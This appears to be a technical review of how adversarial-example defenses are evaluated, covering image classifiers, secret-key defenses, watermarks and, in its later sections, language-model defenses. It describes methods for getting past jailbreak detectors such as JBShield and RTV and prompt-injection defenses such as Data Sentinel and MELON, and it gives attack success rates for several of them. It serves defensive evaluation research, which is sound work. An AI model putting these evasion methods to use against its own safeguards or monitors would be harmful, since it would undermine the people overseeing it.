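### Attacks on the classifier without its defense

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) proposed a network that cleans each picture before Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, labels it. They first trained the network to restore the original pixels. With perturbations limited to 4/255, this raised accuracy under an oblivious attack only from 14.5% to 20.0%, because the classifier's later layers amplified the little remaining noise. They then trained the network to make the classifier's internal outputs match those for the clean picture. This version, the high-level representation guided denoiser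 (HGD), won a defense competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Liao and colleagues counted an attack as white-box if its pictures were made using the target model, which they defined as Inception v3 without the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that these attacks are oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's terms. The denoiser's training data also included pictures made with both of the attacks in the white-box test, so the test mainly measured how well the denoiser removed a familiar kind of noise from new pictures.

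Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the HGD denoiser and the classifier together in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). Accuracy fell to 0% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and the attack could also make the model output a chosen wrong label every time. HGD is an ordinary network with no random steps, so it didn't obstruct the gradient.

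The other defense Athalye and Carlini broke, Pixel Deflection, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. They used BPDA for the replacement step, and accuracy again fell to 0%. They got the label they wanted for 97% of pictures, counting a success only if the defense gave that label in nine runs out of ten.

Liao and colleagues argued that defenses against black-box attacks are more desirable because white-box attacks are less likely in practice. Athalye and Carlini point out that even a black-box attacker may know the defense is there and lack only its parameters. An oblivious test estimates how a system would fare against people who reuse pictures prepared for a well-known classifier. But many earlier defenses passed such tests, so passing one is little evidence of progress.

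Its designers also tested the Robust Sparse Fourier Transform only with oblivious attacks. The defense assumes an attacker can change a limited number of pixels, each by any amount. It breaks a picture down into wave patterns, keeps the strongest ones, and classifies the picture rebuilt from them. The designers attacked the undefended classifier, passed the altered pictures through this filter, and reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with up to 55 of the 784 pixels changed.

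Tramèr and colleagues thought the filter was unlikely to keep 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed, because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. Every step of the filter was already differentiable, so they only had to rewrite it in software that computes gradients. They then ran, without changes, the version of the C&W attack that minimizes the number of changed pixels. It changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 in an earlier test of an undefended model. The model therefore misclassifies about half of the pictures after 15 or fewer pixel changes, so its accuracy at 55 can't be 75%. The median needed may be even lower, because they chose a faster form of the attack that changes more pixels than necessary.

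Mixup Inference was a harder case because its designers did try to adapt. The defense blends each picture with 15 others, using 60% of the original and 40% of the other picture, and averages the classifier's logits over the blends. The attacker's changes shrink by 40%, but so does the picture they are competing with. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, with a classifier that had already been through a form of adversarial training:

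| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the classifier, with no defense in place | 42.5% |
| Oblivious attack on the defended model | 63.4% |
| The designers' adaptive attack | about 57% |
| PGD through the mixing | 43.9% |

The designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times on each image and averaged the resulting changes. If one run raises a pixel by 8/255 and another lowers it by 8/255, the average leaves the pixel unchanged. Running PGD through the mixing instead averages the gradient over the blends before each step, so every pixel whose average gradient is nonzero moves by a full step. The paper's appendix described something close to this better method, but the code averaged the changes from separate runs.

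The defense seems to add 1.4 points at most, and perhaps nothing. Tramèr and colleagues ran only 50 steps because the mixing made the attack require a lot of computation, and they expected that more steps or restarts would lower accuracy further. The original results already suggested that their adaptive attack was poorly suited to the defense, because it did barely better than the oblivious one on an adversarially trained model.

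### Detectors and joint objectives

When the defense is a detector, the result of an oblivious attack is usually a detection rate. Suppose a tester attacks the bare classifier on 100 pictures and fools it every time, and the detector flags 90 of the altered pictures. The tester tried only one altered version of each picture and chose it without considering the detector, so the result doesn't show that the defense stops 90% of attacks.

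To succeed, an attacker needs one version of a picture that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The test found such a version for ten pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 90%. For each of the other 90, it shows only that the one version tried fails, and another version might still meet both conditions.

Finding one requires an objective that covers both conditions. Let $m(x')$ be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is negative when the label is wrong. Let $D(x')$ be the detector's score, and suppose it flags anything above a threshold $\tau$. The obvious approach is to minimize the sum $m(x') + D(x') - \tau$, but this can reward the wrong pictures:

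- Picture A has the wrong label by a margin of 10, but its detector score is 3 above the threshold. The sum is −7, and the detector rejects it.
- Picture B has the wrong label by a margin of 1, and its detector score is 1 below the threshold. The sum is −2, and the attack succeeds.

Minimizing the sum favors picture A. To prevent this, the attacker can stop giving credit for a condition once the picture meets it:

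$$J(x') = \max\big(m(x'),\, 0\big) + \lambda \max\big(D(x') - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, picture A now scores 3 and picture B scores 0. Apart from exact ties, $J$ is zero only if both conditions hold. The attacker still has to choose $\lambda$ to balance the two terms, because logits and detector scores can be on very different scales. The combined function $G$ that Carlini and Wagner used on Gong and colleagues' detector solves the same problem in a different way.

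In Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors, two caught about 98% of oblivious attacks on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner had trained both on pictures made with the C&W attack on the undefended classifier, and tested them on new pictures made the same way. The detectors had not simply memorized the training setup, since they caught targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones. But on CIFAR-10 they caught 70% of the adversarial pictures while also flagging 40% of the ordinary ones, so there the approach failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it.

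An oblivious test supports only one conclusion well, that a detector doesn't work. If the detector fails against an attacker who isn't trying to avoid it, nobody needs to design a better attack to show that it's weak. Carlini and Wagner included the test for this reason and later wished they had made that clear.

Reviews still treated oblivious attacks as a standard test. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) cites Carlini and Wagner's paper and lists the zero-knowledge attacker as one of three that detectors should handle. Athalye and Carlini cut HGD's accuracy to 0% in 2018, but *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim that HGD makes a model more robust to white-box attacks.

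A joint objective that looks right can still fail. Yang and colleagues' Temporal Dependency defense for speech recognition transcribes a whole recording, transcribes its first part separately, and flags the recording if the two transcripts disagree. The designers tested an attack that tried to steer both transcripts toward the attacker's chosen phrase. The attack didn't always succeed, even with no limit on how much noise it could add. With no limit, an attack should always work eventually, if only by drowning out the original speech.

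Tramèr and colleagues reimplemented the attack from the paper's description. The defense cuts the recording at a random point, so they made the attack work for three cuts at once. It produced the chosen phrase and evaded the detector every time. The median change was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defense. They couldn't determine what had gone wrong in the original because its attack code wasn't public. They describe one easy mistake, aiming the partial transcript at whatever the full transcript currently says, which makes the two terms conflict because the full transcript starts out wrong.

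Sometimes an attack works better when its objective leaves out the detector's score. Li and colleagues proposed a generative classifier, which models how pictures of each class arise, and added a detector that rejects pictures with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that a good attack on the classifier alone already got past the detector for 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Minimizing the detector's measure directly was slow and unsuccessful. They then changed each picture so that its internal features matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and this fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. When the features look ordinary, anything a detector computes from them does too. The logit matching that broke "The Odds are Odd" relied on the same idea.

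### JBShield and its replacement

An attack on the jailbreak detector JBShield has to get a harmful answer from the language model and also keep either the harmfulness score or the jailbreak score low. After the original 0% result, Derya and Sunar tried objectives that covered different parts of the task. The last column multiplies their success rates out to successes per 100 prompts:

| What the attack tried to do | Prompts with a finished attack | Success rate among those | Successes per 100 prompts |
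|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Lower both detector scores equally | 98 | 14.2% | 14 |
| Lower the harmfulness score only | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Weaken refusal and lower the harmfulness score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The first attack ignored the detector, which caught nearly all of its prompts. Trying to lower both scores worked badly because changes that reduced one tended to raise the other.

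Derya and Sunar conclude that an attack needs both refusal suppression and an objective aimed at the detector, but their figures don't show this very clearly. The combined attack has a higher success rate than the one aimed only at the harmfulness score, but it finished on fewer prompts, and each attack succeeded on 47 out of 100. Choosing which of the two scores to lower made the largest difference.

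JBShield has a second component that adjusts the model's internal activity when either score is high. The combined attack still succeeded against it 30.7% of the time. Derya and Sunar also recalibrated the detector with different numbers of example prompts and reran the attack each time. Success rates ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the detector's original failure wasn't due to one unlucky calibration.

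The proposed replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the model's internal activity follows a direction associated with refusing. It takes this measurement at five positions in the prompt in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers are far from those of both ordinary harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 of the prompts made to defeat JBShield. At 1%, it caught 81% of them. But these prompts were designed for a different detector, so this was an oblivious test of RTV, much like the one that had made JBShield look strong.

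Derya and Sunar did go on to attack RTV directly, with access to all its settings. Their two attacks succeeded on 4% and 7% of prompts. This is much better evidence than the 164 detections, but there are several reasons to think that a stronger attack exists:

- The better attack used 514 of its 600 allowed steps on average, compared with about 40 for the attack on JBShield. Most attempts ran out of steps, and a longer search might have found more successes.
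- A constant in the objective balances evading RTV against weakening refusal. They tried five values on 20 prompts, and the smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might have done better.
- RTV is worse than JBShield at catching some older jailbreaks. It detected 58% of prompts from PAIR, which uses a language model to write natural-sounding jailbreaks, while JBShield detected 77%.

The PAIR result counts prompts that got past the detector, not harmful answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7%. The two tailored attacks only added a string to the prompt, and the PAIR result suggests that an attacker could do better by starting from natural-sounding text. Derya and Sunar also tested only one model, Llama-3-8B.

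### What transfer attacks are good for

A transfer attack, which uses pictures made on a separate network, is usually a weak test because even a network with no defense can look fairly robust to it. Liao and colleagues made a second set of test pictures with the same two attack methods, but on Inception v4, a related network. At a limit of 4/255, undefended Inception v3 classified 61.2% of these correctly, compared with 14.5% of the pictures made with its own gradients.

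The designers of k-Winners-Take-All relied on transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of their network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree because two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations if they start training from different random weights. A transferred attack therefore often needs a much larger change to the image. They also note that attacks that query the defended model directly can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough, even when they see only the final label.

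As a rule of thumb, Tramèr and colleagues say that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. An attack that succeeds on 45% of pictures shows that robust accuracy is at most 55%, which refutes a claim of 80% but not one of 50%. The k-Winners-Take-All designers claimed robust accuracies of 13.1% and 50.0%. A typical transfer attack would not have refuted either claim, although the true figures were close to zero.

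Transfer attacks are much better at exposing gradient masking, because a defense that only makes its own gradients useless doesn't affect the gradients of another network. If the transferred pictures do more damage than a white-box attack on the same defense, as they did with thermometer encoding, something is wrong with the white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend examining the pictures on which only the weaker attack succeeded to find what they have in common. As with SPSA, finding that the transferred pictures do less damage doesn't show that the gradients are sound.

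An attack made on another model should use a source network that is as similar as possible to the defended one and trained on the same data. If the defense adds layers to an existing classifier, the classifier without those layers is a good choice. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be good sources, and pictures that fool several networks are more likely to fool another.

The source network should also get the pictures wrong with high confidence. A picture that barely crosses its boundary between two classes may fall on the correct side of the defended model's boundary. The C&W attack has a setting for this. To make the model output a wrong label $t$, it minimizes the size of the change plus a multiple of

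$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

When $\kappa$ is 0, the attack has no reason to raise label $t$'s score past the highest score among the other labels. When $\kappa$ is 20, the attack keeps raising it until label $t$ leads by 20. This requires a larger change to the picture, but makes the attack more likely to work on another network.

A transfer attack can also be adaptive if the attacker builds the source model to imitate the defended one. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker did this by training a copy of the defense on different data. An attacker who has the defended model's weights can make a much closer copy. For example, if a defense rounds its logits very finely, the logits barely change but their gradients become zero. The attacker can remove the rounding, attack the resulting model, and test the adversarial images on the original.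 Carlini used this approach on the third version of SABRE.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that BPDA can be seen as a transfer attack of this kind, because replacing the defense with a smooth stand-in gives a nearly identical model that is easier to attack. But BPDA still runs the real defense in the forward pass, and Athalye and colleagues found that an attack using only the stand-in can fail completely. Even a copy designed with the defense in mind may differ too much from the defended model for adversarial images to transfer.

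## What may a defender keep secret?

An attacker has to know how a defense works to copy it accurately, so some defenders keep part of the defense secret and test the defense against attackers who don't know that part. Whether the test is fair depends on what the defender withholds.

Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, lets a defender withhold a small secret, such as a key, but not the design of the defense. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for any such secret:

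1. The secret must be easy to replace. If it leaks, the defender needs an efficient way to generate a new one.
2. The secret must be impossible to extract. An attacker who queries the system should learn nothing about it.

| What the defender withholds | Is it easy to replace? | Can an attacker extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| A secret algorithm | No, someone has to invent a new defense | Often, by studying the outputs or obtaining the code |
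| A secret key | Yes, if a program can generate a new one cheaply | It depends on how the defense uses the key |
| Fresh random draws from a known distribution | Yes, the defense makes new ones for every input | No, past draws reveal nothing about the next one |

Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The defender adds a fixed secret vector to every output, so users see 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. An attacker who has the weights can run the same picture through their own copy and subtract:

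$$(0.75,\, 0.18,\, 0.07) - (0.70,\, 0.20,\, 0.10) = (0.05,\, -0.02,\, -0.03).$$

Carlini and colleagues give a fixed vector added to the model's scores as an example of a bad secret, because a single query reveals it for good. It would be a poor defense even if nobody could extract it, because it cancels out when an attacker compares the scores of two versions of a picture. An attack that follows changes in the scores therefore works as before.

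Now suppose the defender adds fresh noise to each score instead, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker can submit the same picture 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.005.$$

The attacker now has a good estimate of the original scores but still can't predict the noise in the next answer. The attacker has no lasting secret to learn, so the noise meets both conditions and the defender can fairly withhold it. The noise is still a weak defense, because 100 queries are enough to estimate the original scores well. EOT relies on the same effect when it averages gradients over a defense's random draws.

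### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, a defense that a leading security conference accepted in 2023, depended entirely on a secret. Its threat model let the attacker have an ordinary classifier $f$ and see the scores that the defended model returned. The defender kept three things on a server: a mask $M$ that marks which pixels to discard, a pattern $Z$ to put in their place, and a permutation $P$ that swaps the class labels around. The server computes

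$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M) \cdot Z, \qquad F(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).$$

The designers trained $f$ to give an ordinary picture its true label and to give the swapped label when a picture contains the pattern. If $P$ turns 3 into 8, for example, $f$ labels a handwritten 3 correctly but labels it an 8 once the server has inserted the pattern. The server then turns the 8 back into a 3. An adversarial picture made using $f$ alone should fail after these steps.

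The designers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get the secret. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three parts without doing so. (The title refers to GPT-4, which wrote the attack code to his instructions.)

- **The mask.** Carlini submitted a black picture, then pictures with a single pixel switched on. If switching on a pixel left the scores unchanged, the server must have been discarding it. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit take 785 queries.
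- **The permutation.** This step used only $f$ and took no queries. Training had taught $f$ to switch from a label to its swapped partner when the picture changed in a particular way, which made that switch unusually easy to cause. Carlini ran a short attack on every pair of classes and took the easiest target for each class.
- **The pattern.** Carlini started with a guess and adjusted it by gradient descent until his own copy of the defense gave the same scores as the server. This needs about 78 pictures, and he could reuse ones he had already submitted.

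Carlini tested each step on 100 models with different secrets, and every test worked perfectly. He could then attack the defense with full knowledge of it. On the designers' own models, with a limit of 0.25, the attack produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. He also describes this as a drop in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% presumably counts every picture that missed its chosen label as a success for the defense. The designers had given him their code and discussed the defense with him, and he reports that they acknowledged the attack works.

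The AI-Guardian paper did not try to extract the secret through queries. It reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a limit of 2.0, which is twice the full range of a pixel and lets the attacker replace any picture with any other. The secret would also have been awkward to replace. The paper advised users to try different patterns but did not define the set to choose from, and changing the secret means retraining $f$, which learns it during training.

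Carlini began with grey-box access, since he had the classifier but not the secret, and ended with white-box access. The level of access in a threat model therefore describes only what the attacker starts with, and an adaptive attack can gain more access.

### Pictures scrambled with a key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, built a defense on Kerckhoffs' principle, with everything public except a secret key. The key sets the order in which they shuffle the pixels of every picture, and they train the classifier on the shuffled pictures. They describe their attacker as grey-box, meaning someone who knows the architecture and the training data and can see the label for any picture they submit. They concede that an attacker who could see the shuffled pictures would easily find the key or get around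 the shuffling with BPDA.

Shuffling a whole picture destroys the shapes in it, and in a later comparison this defense had only 65% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) preserved more of the structure by shuffling values only within small blocks, using the same order in every block. A block of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 color values, which allows 48!, or about $10^{61}$, different keys by the formula in their earlier paper, *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020).

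They also tried inverting or encrypting half of the values in each block. The encryption version had 92.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, it had 91.5% accuracy, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained network.

AprilPyone and Kiya cite the two conditions for a secret and say that their key meets them, because a defender can replace it by retraining the model and nobody can extract it from the model or the training data. But they also assumed that the attacker gets no output computed with the correct key, and all their attacks, including the ones they called adaptive, used guessed keys. That assumption is hard to justify when the key is on a provider's server, because anyone who submits a picture gets an answer computed with the correct key.

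In their follow-up, *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), AprilPyone and Kiya dropped the assumption. Three attacks that only query the defended model, including Square Attack with 2,000 queries, succeeded at least 98.8% of the time against both block-wise shuffling and Taran and colleagues' defense. None of the attacks had to find the key, so a secret can be impossible to extract and still fail to protect the model.

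To fix this, AprilPyone and Kiya proposed a vote among nine models with different keys. The user sees the scores of one "front-end" model, but the vote decides the label. The three attacks then succeeded less than 9% of the time. This may be only because the attacks relied on the wrong scores. When all nine models used blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, SPSA succeeded 58% of the time. Giving only the front-end model much larger blocks cut this to 9%, probably because its scores were no longer a useful guide to changing the vote. An attack that uses only the final label, such as RayS, would avoid this problem, but AprilPyone and Kiya didn't test one.

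An attacker can also break block-wise shuffling with neither the key nor any queries. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, gave the attacker the classifier's weights, its training data and the full algorithm. Their attack trains a new network $h$ to take the place of the secret transformation, while keeping the classifier $f$ fixed:

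$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(f(h(x)), y)\big]$$

The new network $h$ only has to turn pictures into inputs that $f$ classifies correctly, so it doesn't have to reproduce the shuffling. The attacker then runs PGD on $f(h(x))$ and tries the resulting pictures on the real defense. Against block-wise shuffling, this reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 0% at a limit of 8/255. Taran and colleagues had anticipated something similar. Their threat model assumed that nobody could train a "bypass" system accurate enough to reveal the key in a reasonable time, but this bypass works without revealing the key.

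Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defense of their own, LINAC, which held up better. For each picture, LINAC trains a small network to predict the color at every position, starting from random weights that a secret 64-bit key determines. The classifier receives that network's internal values instead of the pixels. The table shows LINAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 when the attacker has neither the key nor the ability to query:

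| Source of the adversarial pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 93.1% |
| An undefended classifier | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC models with the attacker's own keys | 75.6% |
| One adversarially trained classifier | 39.2% |
| All 23 source models, counting any success | 37.0% |
| The bypass attack | 35.3% |

The adversarially trained classifier did almost as much damage as the bypass, although it was trained without LINAC. The ten LINAC copies imitated the defense closely but with the wrong keys, and they did much less damage. Such imitation was therefore a poor way to adapt to a keyed defense.

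Rusu and colleagues attribute LINAC's resistance to the hidden transformation rather than the classifier behind it, because PGD reduced the bypass classifier's accuracy to 0%. They don't claim LINAC is robust. LINAC's true accuracy under attack is probably below 35.3%, since the bypass and the transferred pictures are unlikely to have failed on exactly the same images.

They also tried 100,000 random keys on clean pictures. The average wrong key gave about 30% accuracy and the best gave 57%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. A wrong key therefore still works to some extent, whereas a good cipher reveals nothing to someone with the wrong key.

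An attacker can sometimes use such partial success to find a working key. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) uses the same kinds of scrambling to make a stolen model useless without its key. It tests an attacker who rearranges parts of a guessed key and keeps the changes that improve accuracy. The attack failed against shuffling and inversion but worked against encryption, the version that had scored 91.5% as a defense against adversarial examples. Encrypted values carry almost no information, so the model relies on the unencrypted ones, and its accuracy helps the attacker locate them. The claim that nobody can extract the key from the model is therefore doubtful for the encryption version.

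### Secrets in prompt-injection defenses

Nasr and colleagues tested two language-model defenses that rely on information the attacker is not supposed to have. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret string and instructs it to repeat the string while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat it, Data Sentinel flags the text, on the assumption that an injection distracted the model. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no injections.

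The test used two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether it is spam. The user asked for one and the attacker tried to make the model do the other. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write the injections, rewarding it for success. Their attack got past the detector in every case, and accuracy was over 80% on both tasks, about the same as with no defense. The successful injections redirect the model without stopping it from repeating the secret string, so replacing the string would be easy but wouldn't help.

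MELON protects AI agents that call tools such as a calendar or an email program. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a hidden dummy request to summarize what the tools returned. A summary shouldn't require the same tool calls as the user's request, so if the second run repeats any call from the first, MELON treats that call as the result of an injection in the tool outputs.

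Nasr and colleagues ran their search attack against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense, and 95% of the time when they gave it the MELON paper and implementation. Because the model and the type of attack stayed the same, this is an unusually direct measurement of how much knowing a defense helps an attacker.

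However, the search that reached 76% used feedback from the target to improve its attempts, so it could adapt to MELON's behavior without knowing the cause and shouldn't be considered an oblivious attack. The informed attacker knew both the design and the implementation details, so the 19-point difference doesn't show how much each kind of knowledge helped. The distinction matters because a defender can quickly reword the dummy request but can't easily replace the idea of running the agent twice.

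### Watermark keys

Image watermarking shows most clearly that an attack can be adaptive without being fully white-box. A watermark is a hidden signal that an image generator adds to its pictures so that a detector can recognize them as AI-generated. A secret key determines the signal, and the detector needs this key to find it. The attacker wants to remove the signal without visibly damaging the picture. The method can be public, but the threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key.

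*Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (2023) gives the attacker a similar generator and the procedure for creating keys. The attacker creates their own key and builds a surrogate detector for it. Since they know everything about this detector, they can compute gradients through it. One attack changes the pixels of each picture to defeat the surrogate detector. The other trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, to remove the watermark as it rebuilds them.

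Ideally, the attack should work for any key the procedure might produce, but in these experiments practicing on one key was enough. The attack is adaptive because the attacker designs it around the watermarking method, but the attacker never has the real key.

*A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) uses several surrogate decoders, which read a string of bits from a picture. The attacker picks a different random string for each decoder, then looks for one small change to the picture that makes every decoder output the string picked for it. About half of each decoder's bits then differ from its normal output. If the change works on all the surrogates, the real decoder will probably output random bits too.

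How much a key protects a system depends partly on how much the system's behavior changes from one key to another. An attack developed on a single watermark key also worked on others, while attack images made on ten LINAC models with different keys mostly failed. Block-wise shuffling also resisted attackers who used their own keys, but the bypass attack broke it completely. A defense that passes tests with wrong keys therefore still needs to be tested against other attacks.

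### What a defender can fairly claim

Defenders have a reasonable case for keeping secrets. Taran and colleagues argue that every secure system contains something the attacker doesn't know, and that a defense without a secret gives up that advantage. They have in mind classifiers that run on protected servers or special chips, where outsiders can't see the internal values. MELON's results also suggest that attackers do worse when they know less, although an attack that works 76% of the time is still a serious threat.

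A secret could also help by making attacks require too much computation. Rusu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Garg and colleagues, who argue that a classifier could be secure because adversarial examples exist but are too hard to compute. Practical defenses are far from this level of difficulty. Nasr and colleagues accept that real systems can rely on computational difficulty, but they distinguish a problem that no available computer can solve from one that takes a cluster of GPUs a day. Attacking LINAC from all 23 source models took about a hundred times as much computation as a standard evaluation, but using just one adversarially trained source model worked nearly as well.

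A defender who relies on secrecy should therefore say what the attacker doesn't know, what queries the attacker can make, and how accurate the model is once the attacker learns the secret. AprilPyone and Kiya's 91.5% applies to an attacker who never sees an answer computed with the correct key. In their abstract, they say that the defense stays accurate "even under adaptive attacks" but don't mention this limit.

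An honest claim for AI-Guardian would have been that an attacker can find the secret for a 28-by-28-pixel picture with 785 queries and then reduce accuracy to 0%. The same method would take about 50,000 queries for a 224-by-224 picture, and a server could notice or block that many. Limiting queries wouldn't have been a complete solution, because Carlini mentions that he also developed an attack that needed none. It worked well, though not as well as the one he published.

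## Can an attack be adaptive without the weights?

An attacker who sees only a defended model's outputs can still adapt to the defense. Knowing how the defense works helps them choose a suitable objective, and the outputs can guide their search. Carlini used both when he recovered AI-Guardian's secret.

### Searching with scores or labels

A score-based attack uses the numbers that a model returns with its answer. If the attacker can compute the loss $L$ from those numbers, two queries are enough to estimate how steeply it rises in a direction $u$:

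$$\frac{L(x + hu) - L(x - hu)}{2h}$$

Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.80 at the first point and 0.84 at the second. The losses are 0.22 and 0.17, so the attacker should move toward the first point. Testing each color value separately this way would take 6,144 queries per step on a CIFAR-10 picture. SPSA saves queries by changing all the values at once in random directions. Square Attack uses trial and error instead of estimating slopes.

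A decision-based attack sees only the final label. Since tiny changes rarely affect the label, the attacker must find the boundary where it flips. They can take a picture the model already gets wrong and blend it with the original. If the halfway blend is still wrong, they try one closer to the original, and if it is right, they try one farther away. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then looks for a direction in which the boundary is nearer to the original.

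An attacker who knows how a defense is designed can tell which kind of attack suits it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used RayS, a decision-based attack, against Alfarra and colleagues' defense because it suited the defense's design.

### When a black-box attack beats a gradient attack

An attacker with white-box access can also run any black-box attack, but a gradient attack can do worse than one that only compares outputs if the gradients are misleading, as they were with the k-Winners-Take-All defense.

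Gradient attacks are also harder to use on text, because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the numbers representing a word, but an attacker has to replace whole words or pieces of words. Nasr and colleagues note that the number of possible prompts is vast and that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

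In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) gave an early demonstration of an adaptive attack that doesn't use the weights. They combined a hand-written prompt with a random search over a short string, keeping changes that made the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. They had the weights of the Llama-2 models, but their search used only output probabilities. On the largest Llama-2 model, the attack succeeded on all 50 harmful requests. The best earlier result they cite was 38%, on a different set of requests.

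Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted the attack to each model, using what they knew about its training and interface as well as its replies. R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist GCG, was unusually vulnerable to prompts containing examples. The Claude models didn't return probabilities, so the random search couldn't run on them, but most of them let users write the beginning of the reply, which was enough for the attack to succeed. The attacks reached a 100% success rate on every model tested, though GPT-4, which judged the replies, wrongly counted several from Claude 2.1 as successes. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

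### Twelve language-model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. All their attacks repeat the same four steps: propose some candidate prompts, score them, select the most promising, and update the method for the next round. They used four kinds of attack:

- **Gradient.** They ran GCG on one defense, RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt.
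- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, for five attempts per session. After 32 sessions on each case, training adjusts the model's weights to favor whatever scored well.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. Each scenario had a limit of 800 queries. Success or failure alone would have given the search no way to measure progress.
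- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

These attackers had different amounts of information about the defenses. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methodology section of each defense's paper. The search mostly reacted to replies, although against detectors it also received the detector's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. The competitors could watch the AI agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them it might have a defense. Under the 2018 definition, the competitors' attacks weren't adaptive, even though they changed tactics in response to what they saw. The search is a borderline case because the researchers who set it up knew the defenses' designs but gave it little of that information.

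The table shows success rates on 80 prompt-injection scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is one of the benchmark's standard templates.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
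| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The largest increase in attack success against Spotlighting, from 1% to 99%, was on a different model, Meta SecAlign. Its developers retrained Llama-3.3-70B to resist injections and had reported an attack success rate of 2%. In the new tests, the fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign alone, and the search succeeded 96% of the time. Most of the apparent protection in the 1% result therefore came from the model rather than from Spotlighting.

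The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so it couldn't have shown whether any defense helped. The search results are more informative. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompt defenses add no robustness, which fits the Gemini results. But on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, or from about 60 scenarios to 38. This drop might not be a real benefit, because the search ran once per scenario and its results vary considerably between runs. Still, their conclusion seems too strong for that model. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible but untested.

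PIGuard resisted the search best of the four detectors, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. A version that blocked less legitimate work might also stop fewer attacks.

Reinforcement learning also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. GCG, a gradient attack, succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, so such attacks can still work on text. The two remaining defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on secrets, and they also failed.

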